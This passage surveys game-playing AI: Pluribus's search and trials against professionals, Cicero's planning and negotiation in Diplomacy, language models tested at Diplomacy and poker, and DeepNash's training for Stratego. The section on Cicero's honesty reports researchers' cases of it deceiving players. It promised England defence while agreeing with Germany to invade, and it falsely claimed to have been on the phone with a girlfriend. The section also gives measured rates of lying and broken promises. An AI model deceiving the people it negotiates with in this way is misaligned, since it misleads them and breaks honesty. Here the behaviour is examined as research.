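B can now choose between the blueprint and two altered versions of it. One multiplies the probability of folding by five and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, so B folds five times in six. The other does the same for calling. B has to make the same choice whether A's hand is winning or losing, since B can't tell which it is. If A never bluffs, B picks the version that folds more, and if A always bluffs, B picks the version that calls more. In both cases A's average drops to 0.58. A can keep the full 0.75 only by bluffing with half the losing hands,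 which is the equilibrium.

Brown, Sandholm and Amos (2018) introduced this method for two-player zero-sum games in *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*. They proved that the search finds an equilibrium strategy if the opponent can choose among all deterministic strategies for the rest of the game and the program is given what each would earn against its own equilibrium strategy. In practice, even a few strategies give the opponent many ways to play, because the opponent chooses separately in each information set. Ten strategies in each of 100 information sets allow 10^100 combinations.

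They tested the method in Modicum, a two-player program that took 700 core-hours to prepare and ran on a four-core processor. The table gives its results in mbb/game, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Version of Modicum | Against Baby Tartanian8 | Against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one fixed value at the limit | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several continuation strategies | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

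Pluribus uses four continuation strategies: the blueprint and three versions of it, each of which multiplies the probability of one action (folding, calling or raising) by five. In Modicum only the opponent could choose among the continuation strategies, which made the program play too defensively. In Pluribus every player still in the hand chooses, including Pluribus itself. If more than two players reach the second betting round, the search stops at the start of the third round or just after the second raise, whichever comes first. From the third round on, the search runs to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm call depth-limited search the most important improvement and estimate that it cut the computation and memory needed by at least five orders of magnitude.

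### Balancing all the hands it could hold

Like Libratus and DeepStack, Pluribus works out a strategy for every hand it could hold before acting on the one it has, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. It also tracks how likely each opponent is to hold each hand.

Pluribus estimates these probabilities by assuming that its opponents have followed the strategy it computed for them. This is the unsafe solving described in the section on Libratus, and an opponent can exploit it by playing differently. Pluribus reduces this risk by always solving from the start of the current betting round, which allows for opponents who changed strategy earlier in that round. It holds fixed only the moves it has already made with its actual hand. Brown and Sandholm preferred unsafe solving to the safe methods because, when done carefully, it tends to win more in practice. It is also about four times faster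 in six-player poker, since the program can ignore hands that a player would already have folded.

During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary processors with 28 cores in total, less than 128 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processors. A search took between 1 and 33 seconds. Against copies of itself, it averaged 20 seconds a hand, about twice as fast as professionals usually play.

### One copy against five professionals

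In the first experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents from 2017. The players used fixed aliases, so they could study each other's habits without knowing who was who, but Brown and Sandholm did not disguise Pluribus. They also asked the players not to collude, which the rules of poker forbid.

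The professionals shared $50,000. Each earned $1 per hand, plus or minus half a cent for every mbb/game won or lost, within limits of $0.40 and $1.60. Results beyond these limits affected the payments to the whole group.

After the AIVAT adjustment for luck, which cut the variance by a factor of about nine, Pluribus won 48 mbb/game with a standard error of 25. With a $100 big blind, that is almost $5 a hand. Brown told Science News that elite professionals hope to win at roughly this rate against weaker players (*Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker*).

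The statistical evidence is weaker than for Libratus. Brown and Sandholm report a P value of 0.028 from a one-tailed test, which checks only for whether Pluribus was better. A two-sided 95% interval would run from about −1 to 97 mbb/game, which just includes zero. Brown and Sandholm also left out 13 hands that the participants played beyond the planned number. Including them would have raised the win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game, which shows how much a few hands can matter even after the adjustment.

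The experiment cannot rank the individual professionals, because AIVAT works well only for a player whose strategy is known. Under a simpler adjustment, the participant who played the most hands (9,121) was ahead by 142 mbb/game, with a standard error of 86. Each player's result also depended heavily on the other people at the table.

### Five copies against one professional

In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands from home against five copies of Pluribus. Carnegie Mellon University describes Elias as the record holder for World Poker Tour titles and Ferguson as the winner of six World Series of Poker events. Each player received $2,000, and the one who did better received another $2,000.

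To further reduce the effect of luck, Brown and Sandholm replayed every hand with a sixth copy of Pluribus in the human's seat and subtracted its result from the human's. The two professionals lost 33 mbb/game on average, with a standard error of 15 and a one-tailed P value of 0.014. Elias lost 40 mbb/game (standard error 22) and Ferguson lost 25 (standard error 20), so Ferguson's loss alone could easily have been bad luck. The copies couldn't collude against the human because they didn't know who was in which seat and didn't adapt to any player.

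The two experiments together are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than professionals who were playing for themselves. Neither tested it against players who cooperate, and 10,000 hands gave the humans little time to search for weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm point out that people learned, with more practice, to beat the AI programs that had defeated top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They suggest this may be because the programs' training methods did not guarantee an equilibrium. Pluribus's method doesn't guarantee one in six-player poker either.

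### What the professionals noticed

Pluribus learned without any human games, so its play is an independent check on conventional poker strategy. It supports the standard view that "limping", which means entering a hand by just calling the big blind, is a mistake for everyone except the player who posted the small blind. Pluribus limped at first in self-play but gradually stopped. Against conventional advice, it made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet is when a player who ended the previous round with a call starts the next one with a bet.

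Smithsonian Magazine reports that Pluribus also used unusual bet sizes and randomized its play better than its opponents. Elias thought its main strength was this use of mixed strategies. He said people try to randomize in the same way, but most can't do it consistently.

### Why self-play can work with many players

MacQueen and Wright offer an explanation for Pluribus's success. Some multiplayer games are a sum of two-player zero-sum games, in which each player faces every other player separately. Self-play leads to an equilibrium in such a game, but that equilibrium doesn't always make a player safe. In the attack-and-defend game, the overall equilibrium had player 0 relaxing in two of the two-player games, where an opponent could profit by attacking. A player is safe if the strategies are also close to equilibrium in each two-player game.

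They turned this into a bound for games that only roughly fit the description. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff when a sum of two-player games replaces the real game. Let γ be the most that a player could gain in any one of the two-player games by changing strategy. With n players, someone who learned by self-play can then earn at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

less against new opponents than in training. The bound assumes that the opponents choose their strategies independently.

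Poker as a whole doesn't split into a sum of two-player games. Suppose a player with a bad card calls, and wins only if both opponents fold. The payoff then depends on what the opponents do jointly. But in MacQueen and Wright's example, the opponents hold good cards and would never gain by folding. Without those folds, the game splits exactly. They conjecture that good Texas hold'em players similarly keep to a part of the game that is nearly a sum of two-player games.

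Texas hold'em is too large to check, so the researchers tested three-player Leduc hold'em, which has eight cards. They ran CFR+ from 30 random starting points and fitted a sum of two-player games to the resulting strategies. On average, δ was 0.009 and γ was 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026. The bound was on average 2.5 times the worst loss they measured when strategies from different runs played each other. In a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players rely on shared conventions, δ and γ were both much higher. The Leduc result supports the conjecture for opponents who also learned by self-play, but it doesn't cover players who collude.

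CFR also came closer to equilibrium in Leduc than researchers had thought. In an earlier study, a player could still gain 0.130 by changing strategy. MacQueen and Wright reduced this to 0.017 with CFR and 0.013 with CFR+.

This doesn't happen in every small poker game. When Ganzfried ran plain CFR for 20,000 iterations on three-player Kuhn poker with five cards, CFR did very well for the first several hundred iterations and then got considerably worse. Fictitious play, an older method in which each player responds to the others' average past behaviour, did better than CFR with both five and six cards. The best results came from running fictitious play first and then adjusting the strategies directly to reduce what players could gain by deviating. This method has been tested only on these very small games. *SpinGPT* (2025), a paper on a poker-playing language model, concludes that newer approaches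 to multiplayer poker have not outperformed those based on CFR.

### When search makes things worse

*Safe Subgame Resolving in Multiplayer Games* (Li and Huang, 2026) examines the other half of Pluribus, its search during play. With two players, a new strategy that doesn't lower the searcher's winnings can't raise the opponent's, but with three, it can move money from one opponent to the other. For example, if player 1 switches to a strategy that wins one more chip from player 2 and loses one more to player 3, player 1's total is unchanged. But player 2 now has a reason to change strategy, so the players are no longer in equilibrium.

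Li and Huang measure the damage by the gap, which is the most that any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. They proved that re-solving a subgame raises it by at most

A + ε + M + Θ.

A is what the searcher could have gained in the subgame by improving on the blueprint, and ε is the part of this gain that the new strategy misses. M adds up how much more each opponent could now earn than the blueprint allowed. Θ limits the change in the players' total winnings, and is zero in poker unless the house takes a cut. A program can calculate the bound after each search and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high.

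They tested this on small poker games, counting a new strategy as harmful if it raised the gap by more than 0.02 antes. One of their solvers, which weights the possible hands as Pluribus does, produced harmful strategies in 20% of cases in three-player Kuhn poker, 36% in six-player Kuhn poker and 2% in three-player Leduc. The check rejected every harmful strategy, but in three-player Kuhn poker it also rejected many harmless ones, accepting only 43% of all strategies. In Leduc it accepted 87%. With six players, a typical search took about 170 minutes and the check about half a minute.

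The theorem applies only to a search that runs to the end of the game. Li and Huang describe the main open problem as extending it to depth-limited search, which Pluribus uses when several players remain in the second betting round. Their gap also measures only what one player could gain by acting alone, so passing the check gives a strategy no protection against collusion.

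## Negotiating with people in natural language: Cicero

Cicero, a program that Meta researchers presented in November 2022, plays the board game Diplomacy with people and negotiates with them in written English. Poker's rules forbid players to team up, but a Diplomacy player who refuses to team up with anyone has little chance of winning.

### Seven powers and no binding promises

In Diplomacy, seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, of which 34 contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each. A player who controls 18 centres wins.

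Every turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Players then write orders for all their units and reveal the orders at the same time. A unit can stay where it is, move to a neighbouring province, carry an army across water or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so taking a defended province requires support, which can come from another player's unit. Much of the negotiation is therefore about who will support whom. But promises aren't binding, so a player who has promised support can attack instead.

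Every player can see the whole board but doesn't know which orders the others are about to write or what they have said to each other. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, so a player with five units has about 12 million combinations to choose from.

Experienced players often end a game in a draw. A common scoring system then gives each player a share of the points proportional to the square of the number of centres they hold. The shares add up to 100%, so seven equally good players would average 14.3% each.

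### Why self-play is not enough

The guarantee that self-play offers in two-player zero-sum games fails when players need to cooperate, because many conventions may work and people use only some of them. In the first section's example of two drivers on a narrow road, a program that practised only with copies of itself might learn to keep left, and it would crash in a country where people keep right.

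*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes DORA, an earlier program from Meta that learned Diplomacy entirely through self-play. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version of the game, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with anyone other than copies of itself.

The obvious alternative is to train a neural network on records of human games to make the moves people would make. Such networks tend to play worse than the people they imitate, and they are easy to trick. Meta (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In past games, people sent such messages only after a real agreement, so the network may leave Paris even if there was no agreement and the move is a blunder.

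### piKL: planning that stays close to human play

A planning method called piKL, which Athul Paul Jacob and colleagues published in 2022, combines the two approaches. It assumes that each player wants a high score but also tends to play as people usually do. Let τ be the imitation policy, also called the anchor, and let Q(a) be the expected value of action a given what the other players do. piKL looks for the policy π that maximizes

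U(π) = Σₐ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π‖τ).

The KL divergence measures how far π is from human play, and the weight λ determines how much that distance costs. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities summing to 1, gives the solution

π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ_b τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ).

The policy starts from the human probabilities and multiplies each one by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose that after the message about Paris, the imitation policy leaves Paris with probability 0.9 and stays with probability 0.1. Leaving would give an average final score of 10%, and staying would give 15%. The difference is 0.05, so the odds of staying rise by a factor of e^(0.05/λ). With a large λ of 0.1, the factor is 1.65 and the player stays 15% of the time. With a small λ of 0.01, the factor is 148 and the player stays 94% of the time.

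The value of an action depends on the other players' policies, which piKL also has to predict, so it repeats the calculation for every player. In each iteration, it computes the value of each player's actions against the others' policies so far, applies the formula and averages the result into that player's policy. The policies approach an equilibrium of a modified game in which players lose points for departing from human play.

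Using a single λ assumes that all players stick equally closely to human habits. Bakhtin and colleagues' variant, DiL-piKL (for "distributional lambda"), draws a new λ for each player in every iteration. To predict the other players' moves, their program Diplodocus usually draws λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability. It chooses its own move with λ = 0.0001, so it predicts fairly human play from the others but picks its own moves almost entirely for points. On the first turn it uses larger values, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

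### Diplomacy without talking

Diplodocus plays no-press Diplomacy, in which players can't send messages and can signal their intentions only through their moves. It learned through self-play, with DiL-piKL keeping its policies close to human play. Bakhtin and colleagues tested it in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one program, and the people knew that one opponent was a program but not which one.

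The table shows the results for the four programs, which played 50 games each. The ± values are standard errors. The rank comes from a rating that also accounts for the strength of the opponents and the power each player was assigned.

| Program | Training | Average score | Rank among 43 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play with a stronger pull toward human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
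| Diplodocus-Low | self-play with a weaker pull toward human play | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | best reply to the imitation policy | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

DORA did slightly worse than the 14.3% that equal players would average. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the errors are too large to show that Diplodocus was better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The difference from BRBot was clearer in games among programs, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, compared with 18% for BRBot, each with a standard error of 1%. Three expert players also reviewed tournament games without knowing which program was which. Each picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest program and the one they would most like to cooperate with.

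### From a plan to a message

Cicero adds conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a strategic module that decides what to do and a language model that writes messages to fit. Each time Cicero sends or receives a message, it goes through the following steps:

1. An imitation model predicts everyone's moves from the board and the conversations.
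2. DiL-piKL refines these predictions, and Cicero picks the move that does best against them while staying reasonably consistent with what it has said.
3. The language model writes several candidate messages that fit the planned moves.
4. A series of filters rejects bad candidates.

When the negotiation period ends, Cicero plays its latest plan.

In the first two steps, a message changes the anchor, but the planner can still depart from it. In one example, Cicero plays France and offers England a truce. If England accepts and asks Cicero to pull back a fleet, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will retreat, and withdraws the fleet. If England refuses angrily, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance of an attack and keeps its defences in place. If England accepts on condition that Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps the armies there,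 because moving them would leave it too vulnerable. Cicero relies on the planner, rather than a separate lie detector, to identify when a player would profit from breaking a promise.

Planning also requires estimates of how good each position is, which Cicero learned through self-play with a form of piKL. Simulating the conversations in those games would have taken too much compute, so Bakhtin and colleagues used one imitation policy for all seven players' moves together. Because this policy had learned from games in which people talked, it already reflected the coordination that talking produces.

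The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 40,408 human games with nearly 13 million messages. To make it follow a plan, the researchers labelled each message with an "intent", meaning the moves that the message implied for sender and recipient. A separate model, trained on turns where the players seemed truthful, produced these labels by predicting the moves as if the conversation had ended in agreement right after the message. The moves that players actually made were unreliable as labels, because some players had lied and others had later changed their plans. In a small test, the predicted labels matched the content of the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

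During play, the intent contains Cicero's own planned move for the current turn and a move for the recipient. From the moves the recipient seems likely to accept, Cicero chooses the one that is best for Cicero. Experts judged 93% of the resulting unfiltered messages consistent with the plan and 87% consistent with the board.

One group of filters screens out nonsense and caught 83% of it in a test. Another rejects messages that make the planned moves seem less likely, and it caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan. A third filter estimates how the other players would react and rejects messages that would reduce Cicero's expected score, such as one that tells a neighbour about a coming attack. Some errors still get through. In one example from Meta, Cicero, playing Austria, contradicts its own request that Italy move to Venice.

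### The league trial

Cicero played 40 games against 82 different people in an online league between August 19 and October 13, 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants.

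Bakhtin and colleagues emphasize that Cicero scored more than twice the human average. But every point Cicero gains comes from its opponents, so a good result also lowers that average. Cicero scored 1.8 times the 14.3% that equal players would get. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best human players.

The website told its users in general terms that it had taken part in AI research, but nobody told Cicero's opponents that they were playing a program until the study was over. Bakhtin and colleagues found no message during a game in which a player seemed to think Cicero was a program, though one player voiced a suspicion after a game. The format may have helped Cicero pass as human, because players had only five minutes to negotiate each turn and people in a hurry also make mistakes. Slower games with longer, more detailed negotiations would be a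 harder test.

### Better at moving than at persuading

The league trial could not show how much of Cicero's success came from talking. Jonathan Gratch, a researcher quoted in USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*, raised this doubt and pointed to the share of messages that didn't fit Cicero's plan or the position on the board.

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) investigated in two ways how much Cicero's messages affected its results. They first had copies of Cicero play 180 games against each other. In each game, three copies could send messages and the other four could not. Depending on the game, the three sent normal messages, only the parts about moves, or random messages from old games. Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while sending the most useful kind of message rather than random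 ones added only 0.2 (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). But copies of the same program may have less need to talk than people do, so this test is weak evidence about negotiation with humans.

They then organized 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Two to four people took part in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats. Cicero won 20 of the games, but it held 99 of the 168 seats and would have won about 14 if all players had been equally good. The number of supply centres at the end is better evidence of its advantage. Cicero averaged more than people did with each of the seven powers, from 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria to 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy.

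To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned orders before each negotiation, and recorded Cicero's plans at the same point. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that wasn't in the recipient's original plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, compared with 10.9% for Cicero. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said that Cicero "struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous", according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

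Unlike the players in the league, these players knew that some of their opponents were programs. By the end of a game they were good at identifying which ones, with an F-score of 0.81 (1 would mean no mistakes). Distrust of programs may therefore explain part of Cicero's poor record at persuasion, and Cicero might have persuaded more people in the league.

### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that controlling the messages through the planner made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners." In a public Q&A on Reddit in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Team member Andrew Goff added that it had only ever "lied" by accident.

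Park, Goldstein and colleagues read the transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception* (2023). In their main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. In another case, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon suggested to Germany that they attack England. After Cicero's servers had been down for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

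Much of the dispute is about whether Cicero already planned to break its promises when it made them. A player who promises support while planning to attack is lying, but one who means the promise and attacks only after getting a better offer has broken a promise without having lied. The demilitarized zone could be a case of a changed plan. Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case could not be, because Cicero had agreed on the invasion before it reassured England.

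*We need to talk about Cicero*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Cicero made a new plan after every message, so each statement could in principle have matched its plan when it was sent. The post calls this reading absurd and argues that what matters is whether Cicero's words and moves misled other players. Park and colleagues' definition of deception also covers any systematic creation of false beliefs for a purpose other than telling the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. The record of Cicero's plans before each message could show whether its promise to England was false when made, but Park and colleagues based their argument on the messages.

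Cicero's design leaves room for false statements even if every part works as intended. Its messages are tied to its real plan only for the current turn. For later turns, the intent comes from a model that imitates people, so a promise about next year reflects what a human player might say. An intent is also just a list of moves, so it cannot represent a conditional promise, such as defending England if someone invades, or a claim about a phone call. The filter that protects Cicero's score also removes messages that would reveal an attack, so the victim isn't warned.

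Wongkamjan and colleagues measured how often players made false statements in their 24 games. People marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. A program also compared the moves players promised in their messages with their final orders. The table gives each result as a share of the messages between sender and recipient.

| Sender and recipient | Recipient thought it was a lie | Sender said it was a lie | Program found a broken promise |
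|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to people | 14.4% | – | 0.76% |
| People to people | 7.1% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| People to Cicero | – | 5.3% | 1.2% |

People suspected Cicero of lying twice as often as they suspected each other, yet Cicero broke promises about half as often as they did. Their suspicions were unreliable, since they recognized only five of the 45 lies that other people told them. The count of broken promises is also rough. Only 51% of the cases flagged by the program that counted them were real, and the program found 71% of the real ones. It could not detect a false promise of an alliance that mentioned no specific move, or distinguish a lie from a later change of plan.

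The evidence supports a narrow version of Meta's claim, that Cicero usually did what it said it would do on the current turn, but not the stronger claim that it never misled anyone on purpose. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) later used Cicero's value estimates to detect proposals from other players that were likely to be deceptive.

### General language models at Diplomacy

Cicero's language model only wrote messages, and a separate planner chose the moves. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether general-purpose language models can do both without training for the game. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), each model played France in 20 games with negotiation against a fixed set of other language models. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best, and larger models generally scored higher. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders contained errors.

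o3 scored higher than Kimi-K2 both with and without negotiation. Its lead was 3.1 points without negotiation, which was statistically significant, and 0.65 points with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Instructions also matter a great deal for some models. Every's *To improve LLMs, coach them like athletes in an arena* reports that GPT-5 went from being easily beaten to being a strong contender in August 2025 when its prompt told it to play more aggressively, while Claude Sonnet 4 played well without special instructions.

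These games had no human players, so their scores can't be compared with Cicero's. The games show that general models can now play and negotiate through a whole game, but not whether those models would beat Cicero or the people it played.

### General language models at poker

In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had language models play two-player no-limit hold'em against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial poker program that combines equilibrium-finding with neural networks. Each model played 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools. The table shows some of the results from March 2026, adjusted for luck with AIVAT and converted to mbb/game.

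| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, highest reasoning setting | −160 ± 30 |
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning setting | −178 ± 37 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 ± 86 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 ± 45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −414 ± 125 |
| Grok 4 | −600 ± 151 |
| Folding whenever possible | −646 ± 33 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 ± 256 |

Every language model lost, but the best ones did far better than GPT-4, which came out less than three years earlier. GPT-5.3 lost by about as much as Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018 and had lost to GTO Wizard AI by 194 ± 41.

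These numbers probably understate how easy the models are to exploit. GTO Wizard AI plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent. In the bluffing game from the first section, a player loses nothing by bluffing too often or too rarely against such an opponent. Provost and colleagues found that the models mostly based their play on the hand they held rather than on all the hands they might hold, and mixed their actions too little. For example, when GPT-5.3 re-raised before the shared cards appeared, it nearly always had one of the very best hands, so a clever opponent could fold. It also misread its own cards in about 2% of hands, confusing cards of the same suit with cards of different suits.

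*How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) also found specialized methods ahead of language models. CFR+ beat every language model tested, including GPT-4o and o4-mini, at Leduc hold'em and limit hold'em. GPT-4o did beat two of three programs trained with other learning methods. The models sometimes reasoned their way to one action and then took another, which the paper calls a "knowing–doing" gap.

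Tournaments between language models can't show whether the models have caught up with specialized programs. o3 won a five-day contest among nine models, but most of them had trouble with bluffing and basic arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament*. *PokerSkill* (2026) argues that language models can play expert-level poker without training or solvers. Even if that is right, expert level is below the level of the best specialized programs, which have beaten leading professionals since Libratus. Specialized programs were therefore still ahead at poker in the spring of 2026. The gap had been closing quickly, and newer language models have come out since.

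## Self-play with regularization: DeepNash and its successors

The poker programs' search needs a probability for every hand an opponent might hold, and Stratego has far too many possible hidden arrangements for that. DeepMind therefore trained DeepNash without search, using a policy network that learned from self-play alone. To make this work, the developers had to keep self-play from cycling through strategies without converging.

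### Why the policies circle

In matching pennies, two players each show a coin. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In equilibrium, both show heads half the time.

Naive self-play goes in cycles here, much as it does in the bluffing game. If player 1 shows heads too often, player 2 shifts toward tails, player 1 follows, player 2 moves back toward heads, and player 1 follows again.

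The replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary game theory, describe this kind of learning. The probability of a move grows if the move does better than the player's average, and shrinks if it does worse:

dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · [ Q(a) − Σ_b π(b) Q(b) ].

Q(a) is the expected payoff of move a against the opponent's current policy. If players 1 and 2 show heads with probabilities x and y, the equations become

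dx/dt = 2x(1 − x)(2y − 1) and dy/dt = −2y(1 − y)(2x − 1).

Under these equations, the product x(1 − x) · y(1 − y) never changes. It equals 1/16 at the equilibrium and less everywhere else, so players who start away from the equilibrium can never reach it. A computer has to learn in steps, and each step follows a straight line where the circle bends. The step therefore lands slightly outside the circle, and the policies drift outward.

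Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that the policies also return again and again to near their starting point in two-player zero-sum games with many moves and hidden information, if the equilibrium gives every move a nonzero probability.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) deals with cycling by averaging the policies from successive iterations. This is harder with neural networks, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally give a network that plays the average of their policies. A program would have to store every past network or train another one to imitate the average, which introduces new errors. DeepMind's researchers wanted the latest policy itself to converge, so that no averaging would be needed.

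### From a circle to a spiral

Regularization penalizes each player for moving away from a reference policy. If the reference in matching pennies is to show heads half the time, a player who shows heads too often has two reasons to change, the opponent's response and the penalty. The players' strategies still cycle around the equilibrium, but each cycle is smaller than the last. Near the equilibrium, a cycle takes 2π units of time, and the distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(−αt), where α is the weight of the penalty. At α = 0.2, the value DeepNash used, each cycle leaves the players at about 28% of their previous distance.

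This example is too easy, because the reference is already the equilibrium. With any other reference, the policies spiral into a point between the reference and good play. In the first section's bluffing game, with the same penalty weight and a reference that picks every move equally often, A would check about 7% of winning hands, although betting them always earns more.

### Regularized Nash Dynamics

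Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the algorithm behind DeepNash, solves this by moving the reference. It repeats three steps.

1. It changes the rewards. If player i makes move aᵢ and the opponent makes move a₋ᵢ, player i receives

   rᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) − α log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ) + α log( π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / ρ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) ),

   where r is the original reward, π the current policy and ρ the reference. Players pay for moves that they make more often than the reference does. The last term hands the opponent's payment to player i, which keeps the game zero-sum.
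2. It runs the replicator dynamics on the changed game until the policies settle at a fixed point.
3. It makes that fixed point the new reference and starts again.

At the fixed point, each move's probability is proportional to ρ(a) · exp(Q(a)/α), where ρ is the program's own earlier policy. Cicero's planner uses the same formula, but its ρ is based on human play.

Perolat and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on matching pennies, starting from a very bad reference in which both players choose heads 99.9% of the time. The table shows their calculation continued until both players choose heads close to half the time.

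| Reference after | Player 1 shows heads | Player 2 shows heads |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| round 1 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| round 2 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| round 3 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| round 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A larger α makes each round settle faster but keeps the fixed point closer to the old reference, so the algorithm may need more rounds.

The 2020 paper proves convergence in two stages. Within a round, the KL divergence between the fixed point and the current policies falls exponentially, at a rate of at least α. From one round to the next, the divergence between the equilibrium and the reference falls by at least as much as the divergence between the new reference and the old one, so the reference keeps getting closer to equilibrium as long as it keeps changing.

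The proof assumes continuous time, exact values for every move, and rounds that run until they reach the fixed point. DeepNash instead learns in separate steps, estimates values from sampled games, and replaces the reference on a schedule rather than waiting for the fixed point, after 10,000 training steps early on and 100,000 later. Perolat and colleagues describe the result as an approximate equilibrium, but they say that finding a best reply to a Stratego policy is computationally intractable, so nobody has measured how exploitable DeepNash is.

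### How DeepNash learned Stratego

A Stratego player wins by capturing the enemy flag or every enemy piece that can move. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranked one leaves the board. The highest piece is the marshal, which loses only if the low-ranked spy attacks it or if it runs into a bomb. Bombs and flags never move, so moving a piece reveals that it is neither.

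DeepNash's network takes as input its own pieces, the last 40 moves and a summary of what each side could know about the other's pieces. The summary includes only what follows from the rules, for example that a piece that has moved can't be a bomb, and not inferences from how a sensible opponent would play. The network first places its 40 pieces one at a time, then on each turn picks a piece and a destination. The same training covers both phases.

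DeepNash trained for 7.21 million steps of 768 games each, or about 5.5 billion games, on 1,024 nodes of Google's AI chips. One of its lead developers told Sokota and colleagues, who later built the rival program Ataraxos, that this took two to three months. From that, they estimate that the training would cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

DeepNash learned to value hidden information. In one game it had lost a major and a colonel, two strong pieces, while its opponent had lost nothing of that rank. But it had located most of the opponent's best pieces and revealed almost none of its own. It estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and won. In another game it chased a colonel with a weak scout, as if the scout were the marshal. The opponent sent its spy to capture the supposed marshal, but lost the spy to the scout.

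### Filtering the moves by hand

The trained network gives every legal move some probability, including terrible ones, and the risk of a blunder accumulates over a long game. A player with a 0.1% chance of blundering on each turn has a 39% chance of blundering at least once in 500 turns. An opponent could shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for a blunder.

During play, DeepNash drops every move with a probability below 3% and rounds the other probabilities to multiples of 1/16. It uses a similar filter late in training, so that the network learns to play with it.

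The developers added several rules specific to Stratego after watching DeepNash play people, including their co-author Vincent de Boer, a former world champion. One rule assumes that a spy next to a known marshal would have attacked it, so a piece that didn't attack isn't the spy. Another stops DeepNash from repeatedly threatening the same piece, behavior that annoyed human opponents and sometimes turned wins into draws.

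A third rule uses a two-move lookahead to remove any move that would leave DeepNash clearly worse off than before, even under the most favourable assumption about the hidden pieces. This is a small exception to the description of DeepNash as a program without search, and it affected fewer than 1.5% of turns in the games against people. Neither this rule nor the one about passed-up attacks significantly raised the win rate against a copy of DeepNash without them, so the only evidence that they help is the mistakes the developers saw in games with humans.

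### How good was DeepNash?

In April 2022, DeepNash played on Gravon, an online games site, and won 42 of the 50 ranked games that its developers counted. This put it third on the site's 2022 and all-time lists. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older Stratego programs, but these played only at an amateur level.

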